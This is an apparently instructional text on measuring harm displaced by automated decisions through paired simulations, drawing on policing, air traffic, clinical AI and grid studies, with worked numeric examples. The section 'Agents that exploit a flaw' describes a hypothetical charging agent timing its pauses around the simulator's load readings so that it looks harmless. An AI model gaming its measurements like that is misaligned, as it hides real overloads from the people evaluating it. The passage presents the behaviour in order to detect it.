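The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a guide for evaluating police projects, advises looking for displaced crime wherever there is a logical reason to expect it. It recommends choosing areas that are free from the influence of other projects and neither too small nor so large that displaced crimes can be hidden among those that would have happened anyway. Paired simulation makes the size of the area less of a problem. With event-keyed random numbers, a district that the action doesn't affect has exactly the same harm in both branches, so it adds nothing to the difference between them. The analyst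 can therefore start with a wide boundary and see where the branches differ. Whoever builds the simulator must still reason about where harm could move, because the simulator can't show harm in a place it leaves out.

### The ledger and the displacement share

A ledger has one row for each part or group, one column for each branch, and a total. In this example, two extra cars an hour go to Mill Street and three to Station Road. Both streets have 400-kilowatt transformers. Without the extra cars, the load is 410 kilowatts on Mill Street and 380 kilowatts on Station Road.

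| Overload in kilowatt-hours | Baseline branch | Decision branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's street | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Mill Street | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Station Road | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | −40 |

The displacement share compares the harm that the decision added elsewhere with the harm it removed from the part it was meant to protect:

displacement share = harm added elsewhere ÷ harm removed locally.

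Here it is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6. The same formula works for harm that moves from one time to another. The table shows the results for the four night-time charging plans, with the evening treated as local and the night as elsewhere.

| Displacement share | Meaning | Charging plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The decision added no harm elsewhere | 27 cars at 2 a.m., 13 at 3 a.m. |
| Between 0 and 1 | Part of the local gain came back as harm elsewhere | 31 and 9 cars, with a share of 0.4 |
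| 1 | The harm added elsewhere equals the local gain | 37 and 3 cars |
| Above 1 | The decision added more harm than it removed locally | All 40 cars at 2 a.m., with a share of 1.3 |

The displacement share counts only the parts where harm rose. In a made-up example from the policing guide, a project prevents 100 crimes in its own area, while crime rises by 50 in one neighbouring area and falls by 25 in another. The displacement share is 0.5 and the net effect is −75 crimes. Combining the two neighbouring areas first would give a share of 0.25 and hide the increase in one of them.

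### Unlike harms and unequal shares

The ten drivers also have to walk home from the public chargers. If each walks for ten minutes, the decision removes 40 kilowatt-hours of overload and adds 100 minutes of walking. When there are several measures, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* offers the choice of calculating each one separately or combining them into a single score.

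Combining different harms into a single score requires weights, and the choice of weights can determine the verdict. The analyst can instead report the weight at which the verdict changes. In this example, the decision is an improvement if preventing one kilowatt-hour of overload is worth more than 2.5 minutes of walking. If every kind of harm falls, the verdict doesn't depend on the weights.

A lower total can also leave one group worse off. Total overload in the ledger falls by a third, but Mill Street's overload triples, and its residents gain nothing from the controller. If the controller sends cars there every evening, the same transformer always takes the extra strain. Alternating between several streets might produce a similar total and spread the burden more evenly. The ledger shows who bears the burden, but deciding which arrangement is fair requires a separate judgment.

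The choice of rows can also hide losses. Merging the controller's street with Mill Street, for example, would leave a single row that falls from 120 to 60. The analyst should therefore name the groups before running the branches.

### Chain reactions in air traffic

An aircraft that turns away from one neighbour can fly into the path of another. This differs from the induced collisions in the drone study, where each encounter involved only one other aircraft. Air traffic researchers measure such chain reactions with the domino effect parameter (DEP). They simulate the same traffic with conflict resolution switched on and off, and calculate

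DEP = (conflicts with resolution ÷ conflicts without resolution) − 1.

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come too close, and resolution means manoeuvring to prevent this. In *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, Sunil, Maas and colleagues (2016) compare simulation runs with and without resolution, and sort conflicts into those that arise only without it, only with it, or in both runs. Suppose 200 conflicts arise without resolution. With resolution, 150 of these still arise, 50 do not, and 80 new ones appear, making 230 in total. The domino effect parameter (DEP), which measures the proportional change in the number of conflicts, is 230 ÷ 200 − 1 = 0.15.

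The DEP is the risk ratio minus one, applied to conflicts across a whole airspace. A conflict that arises in both runs counts in both, even if the aircraft then resolve it safely. The DEP therefore shows whether manoeuvres create more conflicts than they prevent, but not how many aircraft come too close.

*The Effect of Swarming on a Voltage Potential-Based Conflict Resolution Algorithm* (Maas, Sunil and colleagues, 2016) compared two algorithms that let aircraft keep themselves apart without a ground controller. The basic one treats aircraft in conflict like electric charges that repel each other. The swarming version also steers each aircraft towards the average direction and position of its neighbours. The researchers used five scenarios at each of five traffic levels, from 50 to 350 aircraft an hour. They ran every scenario with each algorithm and again without any conflict resolution,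 making 75 runs.

The swarming version had a positive DEP at every traffic level, because lining up with neighbours triggered new conflicts. The basic algorithm had a negative DEP at every level, and it fell further as traffic grew. This surprised the researchers, who had expected detours to lengthen flights and lead to more encounters. They tested three possible explanations:

- Aircraft might have escaped conflicts by climbing or descending. But when the researchers kept all aircraft at one altitude, the DEP was even lower.
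- Detours might have postponed conflicts until after the hour in which the researchers counted them. Counting conflicts over the entire simulation made very little difference.
- The scenarios might have contained lines of conflicts that one manoeuvre could solve together, because the program that generated them sought as many conflicts as possible. New scenarios without this goal changed the values, but the basic algorithm's DEP remained negative.

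The remaining explanation is that repulsion spreads the aircraft over more of the airspace, so fewer of them meet. Maas and colleagues consider this likely but didn't test it directly, and the checks on altitude and scenarios used only one scenario per traffic level. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (Hand, Mao and Feron, 2010) reports another way for one manoeuvre to help later traffic. In its simulations of two crossing streams, some aircraft used a corridor that an earlier aircraft had opened, so they didn't have to move as far.

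The comparison also depends on how harm is measured. Swarming caused many more conflicts than the basic algorithm, but only slightly more cases in which aircraft actually came too close. Detection errors affect the comparison too. When Maas and colleagues added turbulence and position errors, the number of conflicts without resolution rose thirteenfold, largely because of false alerts. A DEP calculated with noisy detection is therefore not comparable with one calculated under ideal conditions.

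A negative DEP at moderate traffic levels doesn't guarantee one in a crowded sky. Sunil and colleagues report simulations in which the DEP rose from negative to positive at extreme densities. To explain this, they express it as

DEP = *p* × *t* × 1 ÷ (1 − *E*) − 1.

Here *p* is the probability that two aircraft conflict when conflict resolution is used, divided by the probability when it isn't, and *t* is the same ratio for total flight time. *E* is the average number of new conflicts that arise during one manoeuvre. If spreading out the aircraft reduces *p* to 0.7, detours raise *t* to 1.05 and *E* is 0.1, the DEP is −0.18. If *E* rises to 0.5, the DEP becomes +0.47. As *E* approaches 1, each manoeuvre leads to about one more, and the number of conflicts grows without limit. Sunil and colleagues had not yet worked out how the three factors depend on traffic density, so the model explains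 the pattern but can't predict the density at which the DEP turns positive.

Some newer software searches for chain reactions before it acts. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Mallard, an agent that directs aircraft along fixed routes. It works as follows:

1. Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic and looks for pairs of aircraft that would come too close.
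2. For one such pair, it tries a standard solution, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes.
3. It simulates the entire airspace again with the new plan.
4. If the change creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that one in the same way, or goes back and tries a different solution.
5. It issues instructions only after finding a plan that keeps all the aircraft apart, including with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of communication.

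Mallard's simulation includes the aircraft in its own sector (the block of airspace it controls) and those due to enter within 15 minutes. Mallard could still pass difficulties on to the next sector, although aircraft have to meet agreed conditions when they leave. Kent and colleagues have tested Mallard only in simplified scenarios, where it resolved the conflicts. Its search checks whether a plan is safe, but an evaluator would still have to compare the plan with a baseline to learn what it changed.

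### When benefits spread to the neighbours

Criminologists have long asked whether preventing crime in one place pushes it next door. They can't rerun a town without the police project, so they estimate the baseline from a similar area. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, present a measure they developed for this purpose, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from three areas:

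- the target area *A*, where the project takes place
- the buffer area *B* around it, where crime might move
- the control area *C*, which resembles the target but is far enough away that the project shouldn't affect it.

With subscript 0 for the period before the project and 1 for the period after it,

WDQ = (*B*₁ ÷ *C*₁ − *B*₀ ÷ *C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁ ÷ *C*₁ − *A*₀ ÷ *C*₀).

Dividing by *C* allows for changes that affected the whole region. If crime fell in the target relative to the control, a negative WDQ indicates displacement and a positive one indicates that the benefits spread to the buffer. A WDQ below −1 means the increase in the buffer was larger than the reduction in the target. If crime didn't fall in the target relative to the control, there was no gain to displace, so the analyst shouldn't calculate the WDQ.

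The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies the formula to a neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police combined stricter enforcement with better lighting, fencing and youth programmes. The table also shows how many crimes would have been expected in each area if crime had risen by 3 percent, as it did in the control area.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected after | Difference from expected |
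|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 207 | 110 | 213.7 | −103.7 |
| Buffer | 178 | 157 | 183.8 | −26.8 |
| Target and buffer | 385 | 267 | 397.5 | −130.5 |
| Control | 308 | 318 | | |

The WDQ is the buffer's difference divided by the target's, or −26.8 ÷ −103.7 = 0.26. The illustration prints 0.411, but its counts give 0.26. For every four crimes the project prevented in the target area, it prevented about one more in the buffer. If crime in the buffer had risen instead, the WDQ would have been negative, and its size would have equaled the displacement share.

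Like the displacement share, the WDQ is unreliable when the local gain is small. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, studied crime around housing estates during redevelopment. At one site in Washington, D.C., property crime had barely fallen relative to the control area, so the denominator was only −0.03. The WDQ was −46 in the nearer buffer and −60 in the farther one. Dividing by a number so close to zero produced these large values, so they don't mean that the project displaced dozens of crimes for each one it prevented.

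Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that the weighted displacement quotient can't have a confidence interval and proposes a difference that can. An evaluator with paired simulations can likewise report the net effect and its interval first. If the evaluator also reports a displacement share, it is better to divide the average harm added elsewhere by the average harm removed than to average the shares from separate runs, because a few runs with tiny local gains could dominate that average.

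Crime researchers find displacement less often than many people expect. Bowers and Johnson found that when burglary-prevention schemes worked, benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than burglaries were to move there. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces a summary of 102 studies of crime prevention. Researchers in those studies looked for crime moving to other places 272 times and found it in 23 percent of cases, while benefits spread to other places in 37 percent. Crime moved to other times more often than benefits did, in 36 percent of 31 cases compared with 16 percent.

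These figures can't be used to estimate how often automated decisions displace harm, because a burglar who finds one house locked may give up, while a car that can't charge on one street still needs electricity. But the figures do show why a ledger needs to record improvements elsewhere. Otherwise, an evaluator could reject a decision with a small local benefit but a large total benefit.

### When parts of one run affect each other

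Using the WDQ means assuming that the project doesn't affect the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* warns that if benefits spread there, the project will seem less effective than it was. Suppose the Lancashire control area would have had 340 crimes without the project instead of 318. The expected total for the target and buffer would then be 425, so the project would have prevented 158 crimes there rather than 130.5. It would also have prevented 22 in the control area, which the original calculation treats as background change.

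Interference, in statistics, occurs when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. It can make a useless decision look excellent. Suppose two identical streets each have 100 kilowatt-hours of overload, and a controller on one street sends ten of that street's cars to the other. If this only moves overload between the streets, comparing them will make the controller look effective even though the total overload is unchanged.

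| Overload in kilowatt-hours | Street 1 | Street 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Controller on street 1 only | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Controllers on both streets | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the middle case, the controller saves nothing in total. But an analyst who ran only that case would find 0 kilowatt-hours on the treated street and 200 on the untreated one, which would suggest a saving of 200 kilowatt-hours per street. Choosing the treated street at random wouldn't correct this error, because the controller would still send that street's cars to the untreated one.

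Whole-system branches avoid this error because the analyst compares each street with itself in the other branch, so an untreated street no longer has to represent what would happen without the controller. The analyst then adds up the differences across all streets. The simulation must still represent how cars move between streets, and each pair of branches provides one observation of the whole system rather than one for each street.

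The simulation also has to apply the decision at the scale being evaluated. A controller on one street might send cars to neighbouring streets with spare capacity, but controllers on every street would soon use up that capacity. To evaluate a citywide installation, the decision branch should have controllers throughout the city.

### Separating other agents' reactions from changes in the environment

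The ledger shows where harm moved but not how. Mill Street might overload because extra cars arrived or because its own controller reacted badly to them, and each cause would need a different remedy.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two routes in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. In one simulated case where treatment failed, the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead chosen vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success.

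That change would have altered both the patient's condition and the later decisions of the AI and the clinician. To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a hybrid case in which the patient still receives the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and the clinician later act as they would have after the alternative treatment.

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Probability of success |
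|---|---|---|
| Original | As recorded | 0 |
| Original | As they would be after the alternative | 0.374 |
| Alternative | As they would be after the alternative | 0.82 |

The difference between the first two rows, 0.374, is the effect through the agents' decisions and makes up 45.6 percent of the total effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4 percent, is the effect through the patient's condition. The outcome is success, so a positive effect is an improvement.

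The two parts add up to the total because each step in the table changes only one thing. Changing the treatment while keeping the later decisions as recorded would also isolate an effect through the patient's condition, but it could give a different number because, for example, a treatment might work only if the right treatment follows it. Adding that number to the 0.374 would then not give the total.

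Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result, to divide the agents' part of the effect between the AI and the clinician. With two agents, the AI's share is the average of what its reactions add when the clinician's later decisions stay as recorded and what they add when the clinician also reacts. The clinician's share is calculated the same way. In this case, the AI's reactions account for about 26.5 percent of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19 percent.

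This division can affect how people assign blame. A clinician can be expected to know how a treatment affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician would then bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

They also examined 8,728 alternative actions, each with an effect of at least 0.8, from 600 failed treatments. The sum of the AI's and the clinician's separately measured effects could differ from their joint effect by as much as 95 percent, whereas the Shapley values always added up to the joint effect. The more the clinician trusted the AI, the less of the effect came from the clinician's later decisions, and with complete trust none of it did.

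The percentages depend on an assumption about chance, similar to the monotonicity assumption for single cases, so another model that fits the same data could divide the effect differently.

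## Checking that the result does not depend on the simulator

Replay with many seeds makes a paired difference precise, but not necessarily true. Hut and Masoero split the total error of a simulated effect into two parts in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026):

total error = approximation error + sampling error.

Extra runs reduce sampling error, which arises because the analyst runs only some of the possible cases. They do not reduce approximation error, which is the gap between the true effect and the effect the simulator would give with unlimited runs.

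Suppose the street's controller has 27 cars charge at 2 a.m. and 13 at 3 a.m. In the simulator, this removes all 100 kilowatt-hours of overload. But on a cold night, each car that has stood outside for hours draws 12 kilowatts instead of 10, because it has to warm its battery. The load at 2 a.m. is 454 kilowatts, which overloads the transformer by 54 kilowatt-hours, so the true effect is −46 kilowatt-hours rather than −100. A simulator that leaves out battery heating makes this error with every seed. Subtracting the baseline doesn't cancel the error, because in the baseline cars charge on arrival, when their batteries are still warm.

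### Recorded traffic that doesn't react

Many driving simulators rebuild a scene from a recorded drive. In log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, which can cause false collisions. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running four driving programs through 656 pairs of episodes. In each pair, one episode used log replay and the other used reactive vehicles, which brake when something blocks their path.

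| Episodes with a collision | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |

Almost all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end collisions, and few of them followed hard braking by the tested car. The rise in at-fault collisions could be chance, since the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −2 to +10 percentage points. The four programs ranked in the same order, although the differences between adjacent programs were too small to distinguish them. Log replay therefore gave a badly wrong picture of why the cars crashed, but there is no clear evidence that it misidentified the best program. Nobody has yet tested whether the reactive vehicles behave like real drivers.

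The scoring rules can have a similar bias. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that rules that reward staying close to the recorded drive disadvantage programs that don't imitate people, even in reactive traffic.

### Missing parts and unvisited states

A simulator that leaves out the place where displaced harm ends up will overstate the benefit. For the ten cars sent to public chargers, a model of only the controller's street would give an effect of −100 kilowatt-hours instead of −40.

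The analyst can sometimes put a limit on the missing harm. The ten cars move 100 kilowatt-hours of demand to other streets, and each kilowatt-hour can add at most one kilowatt-hour of overload there. The net effect therefore lies between −100 and 0 kilowatt-hours, so the decision can't have increased total overload, but it may not have reduced it either.

Another problem arises when engineers fit a simulator only to states that the old policy visited. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The network's public recording covers 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. Singh trained new simulators from scratch, trained walking policies inside them, and tested those policies in a separate physics model. Every simulator produced policies that fell or stood still.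 The absence of falls may not be the only reason, because Singh's main training set was also only 0.13 percent of the size that the robot's original researchers reported using.

An analyst can at least record when a branch leaves the range of the data. In *AETHER*, Li and colleagues trust a simulated step only while the car is within 2 or 3 metres of the recorded path, depending on the driving program, and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. With reactive traffic, 64 percent of at-fault collisions happened during trusted steps. Simulator error might have caused the rest, so the paper reports them separately. Deleting the runs that stray would be a mistake, because the decision itself affects which runs stray.

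### Agents that exploit a flaw

Training an agent in a simulator can make the simulator's errors matter more, because the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose the street's simulator records the transformer's load once every 15 minutes. A controller trained there may learn to pause all charging for the minute of each reading. The simulator would then record no overload under any seed, while a real transformer would be over its limit most of the time. The baseline, charging on arrival, does not time its charging around the readings, so the error remains in the paired difference.

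*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure as a reversed ranking. With *V* for the value of a policy, a simulator is exploitable if there are two policies *A* and *B* such that

*V*(*A*) > *V*(*B*) in the simulator, but *V*(*A*) < *V*(*B*) in reality.

Suppose the available policies include every small adjustment to some starting policy, and that they differ in quality both in the simulator and in reality. The paper proves that the simulator's ranking then either matches the real ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair of policies. That pair may not be the one an analyst is comparing, but training searches through many policies and keeps those that score well, which favours policies the simulator overrates.

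The paper also derives a safe horizon, within which large reversals can't occur. Staying within it makes delayed harm harder to find, because that search needs a long horizon.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value. A simpler precaution is to test the agent in a simulator that was not used to train it. In the street example, reading the load every minute would expose the trick.

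### Reproducing past outcomes and past effects

The analyst should first check that the simulator reproduces past outcomes over the full horizon, using data held out from fitting. Short tests can mislead. When Singh removed 30 percent of the weights from trained simulators, the simulators kept 90 percent of their advantage over a no-change forecast at one step ahead, but only 39 percent at two seconds.

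A simulator that matches old data can still be wrong about a new action, because the data may contain nothing like it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that the traffic model MTR copied recorded movements less accurately than another model, CTG, but caused fewer collisions when the tested car left its recorded path. Singh also adjusted the robot's published simulator to new data in 18 ways. All 18 versions predicted movement better than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed. In a secondary test, Singh took a policy already known to walk and ran it in each simulator. The results were a good guide to which simulators would produce walking policies.

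The next check is therefore whether the simulator reproduces the effects of past interventions. Online shops have records of many such effects from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a page. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated one such test with eight shopper simulators. The simulated change in click rate ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real change. One simulator, STA, had matched shoppers' overall click rate across repeated visits more closely than any other, but it produced only 0.297 times the real effect. All eight got the direction right, so they would all have passed a check of the sign alone. The closest simulator produced 0.713 times the real change, though a single A/B test can't show whether it would do as well on another.

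Hut and Masoero checked simulated customers, played by a general-purpose AI model, against 67 past comparisons from marketing tests. The simulated customers overreacted, with a typical error several times the median real effect. The direction of the simulated effect matched the historical result in 70 percent of cases. Always predicting an increase would have been right in 57 percent, and repeating the same real experiment would match the original result only about 69 percent of the time, because the real effects were small and noisy. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 percent isn't clear evidence of any skill.

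They then corrected the simulator using customers' behaviour before each test began, when the true outcomes were already known. In 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold. The correction made the effects a realistic size, but it isn't evidence that their directions were right.

### Trying other parameters and rival models

Several sets of parameters usually fit the past about equally well, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with each of them. Good candidates are the action limits, since less vertical room reversed the ranking of the two drone policies, and the reaction time of a simulated human driver. For a single doubtful parameter, the most useful number is often the value at which the verdict changes. If each car draws *x* kilowatts at night, where *x* is between 10 and about 20, the effect of the 27–13 plan is

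27*x* − 270 − 100.

This reaches zero at about 13.7 kilowatts. The analyst can then ask a battery engineer whether heating could plausibly add 3.7 kilowatts per car.

Changing a model's parameters can't add a mechanism it lacks, so the analyst also needs rival models. These may disagree, as the two grid models did about extreme events. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, scored driving programs under eight models of the surrounding traffic. The table compares PDM, a rule-based program, with PPO, which learned by practising against copies of itself. Both drove the same 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios. Higher scores are better.

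| Surrounding traffic | PDM | PPO | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rules | 63.9 | 58.1 | PDM |
| Learned by self-practice | 67.1 | 64.6 | PDM |
| Learned from recordings | 61.1 | 56.8 | PDM |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 | PDM |
| Aggressive drivers | 55.4 | 58.0 | PPO |
| Normal drivers | 53.6 | 55.3 | PPO |
| Cautious drivers | 47.7 | 52.3 | PPO |
| A mixture of these three styles | 51.6 | 55.4 | PPO |

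The sign of the difference changes in four of the eight models. An evaluator should report that count, but not as a 50 percent probability that PPO is better. All four models that favour PPO use the same neural network with different settings, so their results are closer to evidence from one alternative model than from four. In another 1,000 scenarios, chosen for their difficult interactions, PPO scored higher under all eight models.

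Swapping one component at a time shows which assumption matters most. When Li and colleagues replaced the traffic in *AETHER* with a few cars following simple rules, about half the episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse. Rerunning the unchanged simulation changed the outcome in at most about one in ten. The swap changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so it can't show which was responsible.

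### Random events and model error

Suppose four models of a neighbourhood reproduce past nights about equally well, and the analyst runs 1,000 pairs in each. The invented effects below are in kilowatt-hours of overload per night.

| Assumption | Average effect | Standard error, 1,000 pairs | Standard error, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm batteries, drivers accept the schedule | −60 | 2 | 1 |
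| Cold batteries | −35 | 2 | 1 |
| Some drivers override the schedule | −20 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold batteries and overrides | +5 | 2 | 1 |

The standard errors measure uncertainty from random events. The spread of the averages, which have a standard deviation of 27, reflects uncertainty about the model. Running four times as many pairs halves the standard errors but leaves this spread unchanged.

It would be more honest to report that the effect ranges from −60 to +5 across the four models, and changes sign in one of them, than to pool all 4,000 original pairs. Pooling would give an effect of −27.5 with a standard error of about 1, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Finding out how many drivers override the schedule would now be more useful than running another million seeds.

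### When only logs exist

Sometimes there is no usable simulator, only a log of what the old policy did and what followed. Importance weighting estimates how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to recorded cases that the new policy would have made more common. The weight of a case is the product, over all its decisions, of

probability of the recorded action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy.

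Suppose an old controller postponed charging on 20 percent of nights, chosen at random, and a new one would postpone it on 80 percent. Postponed nights get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 0.25. If overload averaged 40 kilowatt-hours on postponed nights and 100 on the others, the estimated average overload under the new controller is 0.2 × 4 × 40 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 52 kilowatt-hours.

A doubly robust estimate adds a model that predicts the harm from each action. For a single decision, it averages

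predicted harm under the new policy + weight × (recorded harm − predicted harm for the recorded action).

The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Meng and colleagues similarly correct predictions with a random sample of replays, but here the analyst can check only the actions recorded in the log.

Both methods need overlap, meaning that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take in the same state. If the old controller never chose 3 a.m., its log has no data on what happens then. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. An operator who switched the controller off before big football matches, without noting why, would break this condition.

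Importance weighting fails over long horizons because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one picks one of them 60 percent of the time. After 20 decisions, the effective sample size is a little less than half the number of recorded cases. After 200 decisions, or about 17 hours of five-minute steps, 100,000 recorded cases have an effective sample size of about 39. If the new policy always picked the same action, only about one recorded case in a million would match it for 20 decisions.

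The problem may not be visible in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the variance of the weights from 100,000 simulated episodes. The estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which is impossible for the true variance. The estimate was wrong because nearly all the variance comes from episodes too rare to appear in the sample. The survey also describes a remedy, which weights each moment by how much more often the new policy would reach the state at that moment than the old policy did, instead of multiplying all the earlier ratios. This requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next.

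### Shadow running and staged trials

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and records what it would do, while the existing system stays in control. This shows whether real situations resemble the simulated ones and whether the agent would act as often as the simulation predicted. It can't show the effect of the actions, because they are never carried out. For example, the street's cars still charge on arrival, so shadow running can't show whether the agent would create a new peak at 2 a.m.

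Measuring the effect requires a real trial, usually run in stages that get larger as confidence grows. Before each stage, the analyst should write down the effect the simulator predicts at that scale and the range of predictions across rival models. A result outside that range is a reason to revise the simulator before starting the next stage.

Aviation follows a similar sequence. Katz and colleagues describe how the developers of ACAS Xa, the successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools. That is too few flights to establish a low collision risk. Even if all 279 encounters were independent and none ended in failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 1.1 percent. Airline pilots then used the system in ordinary operations for nine months, which revealed that its traffic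 alerts and aircraft tracking needed changes. After deployment, each aircraft broadcasts a report whenever the system tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so researchers can keep looking for problems.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) directly compared simulated and real effects in video streaming. Streaming software chooses the picture quality of each short piece of video, and playback stalls if the next piece arrives late. The researchers wanted to improve BOLA1, a method for choosing quality that stalled 82 percent more than a rival, BBA. They had logs from Puffer, a public streaming service that assigns methods to viewers at random.

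A conventional simulator replays the download speeds in those logs, but those speeds depend partly on the old method's choices. A connection takes time to speed up, and a small piece of video may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. CausalSim instead estimates the underlying state of the network and recalculates the speed for each new choice. The researchers used it to test more than 150 variants in two days, then ran one improved version of BOLA1 on Puffer.

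| | Stalling of the new version relative to BBA |
|---|---|
| Simulator replaying recorded speeds | 1.34 |
| CausalSim | 0.63 |
| Real viewers | 0.70 |

The conventional simulator predicted the wrong sign for the effect, and more runs would not have corrected it. CausalSim predicted the right sign and nearly the right size, even though the viewers and networks had changed since the researchers collected the logs. The trial covered one new version on slow connections, so it is strong evidence for that change but weaker evidence for the simulator in general. In a separate test on the old logs, CausalSim misranked two methods with similar performance.

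## A complete comparison with numbers

The example below is invented and small enough to check by hand. A utility runs two feeders, A and B, which are lines that carry power from a substation to customers. Each can carry at most 100 megawatts (MW). On many evenings A exceeds its limit between 6 and 7 p.m. (hour 1), and the utility wants a controller to prevent this. It is considering three policies:

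- Policy 1 postpones 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) of A's demand from hour 1 to hour 2.
- Policy 2 moves 20 MW of A's demand to B during hour 1.
- Policy 3 postpones only A's excess over 100 MW, also from hour 1 to hour 2.

Harm is the energy a feeder carries above its limit, so a load of 115 MW for one hour on a feeder with a 100 MW limit counts as 15 MWh. The baseline is to do nothing, leaving all demand on its original feeder and at its original time. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) uses a similar baseline to test agents on a simulated transmission grid. An agent scores above 0 if it keeps the grid running longer and more cheaply than doing nothing, and above 80 if it also beats a reference solution that has no overloads.

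The analyst runs six seeds, each standing for one evening. Demand doesn't depend on the policy, so a seed gives the same demand in all four branches.

| Seed | A, hour 1 (MW) | A, hour 2 (MW) | B, hour 1 (MW) | Overload under the baseline (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 70 | 90 | 15 |
| 2 | 115 | 90 | 70 | 15 |
| 3 | 110 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| 4 | 120 | 75 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 0 |
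| 6 | 110 | 85 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 70 |

All other hours stay below the limit in every branch, so a two-hour horizon and a boundary around both feeders capture all the harm.

### From one hour on one feeder to the full ledger

Each policy appears to remove all 70 MWh if an evaluation counts only A in hour 1, but the full ledger gives a different result.

| Overload in MWh, all six seeds | Baseline | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
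|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hour 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, hour 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| B, hour 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Displacement share | | 40/70 = 0.57 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 10/70 = 0.14 |

Policy 1 moves more than half of the harm to a later hour, and policy 2 moves the same amount to another feeder.

Regulators already guard against the first kind of displacement. *Load Impact Estimation for Demand Response* (California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), 2008) sets rules for evaluating programmes in which customers use less power when supply is short. Evaluators must estimate the effect for every hour of the day, partly because air conditioners "snap back", working harder once an event ends. Separate estimates for each location are optional, so evaluators could follow these rules and still miss what policy 2 does to B.

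*Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model of a three-zone electricity market. A flexible consumer can move demand between zones to reduce its own costs, but in one case this raised the cost of running the whole system by 3.4 percent.

### Which evenings improved

The next table gives the baseline's overload minus the policy's. This is the paired difference with its sign reversed, so positive numbers are improvements.

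| Reduction in MWh | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Seed 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Seed 3 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Seed 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Seed 5 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Seed 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Seeds helped / harmed / unchanged | 4 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 1 |

In seed 2, for example, policy 1 lowers A to 95 MW in hour 1 but raises it to 110 MW in hour 2. Overload falls by 5 MWh, from 15 to 10 MWh.

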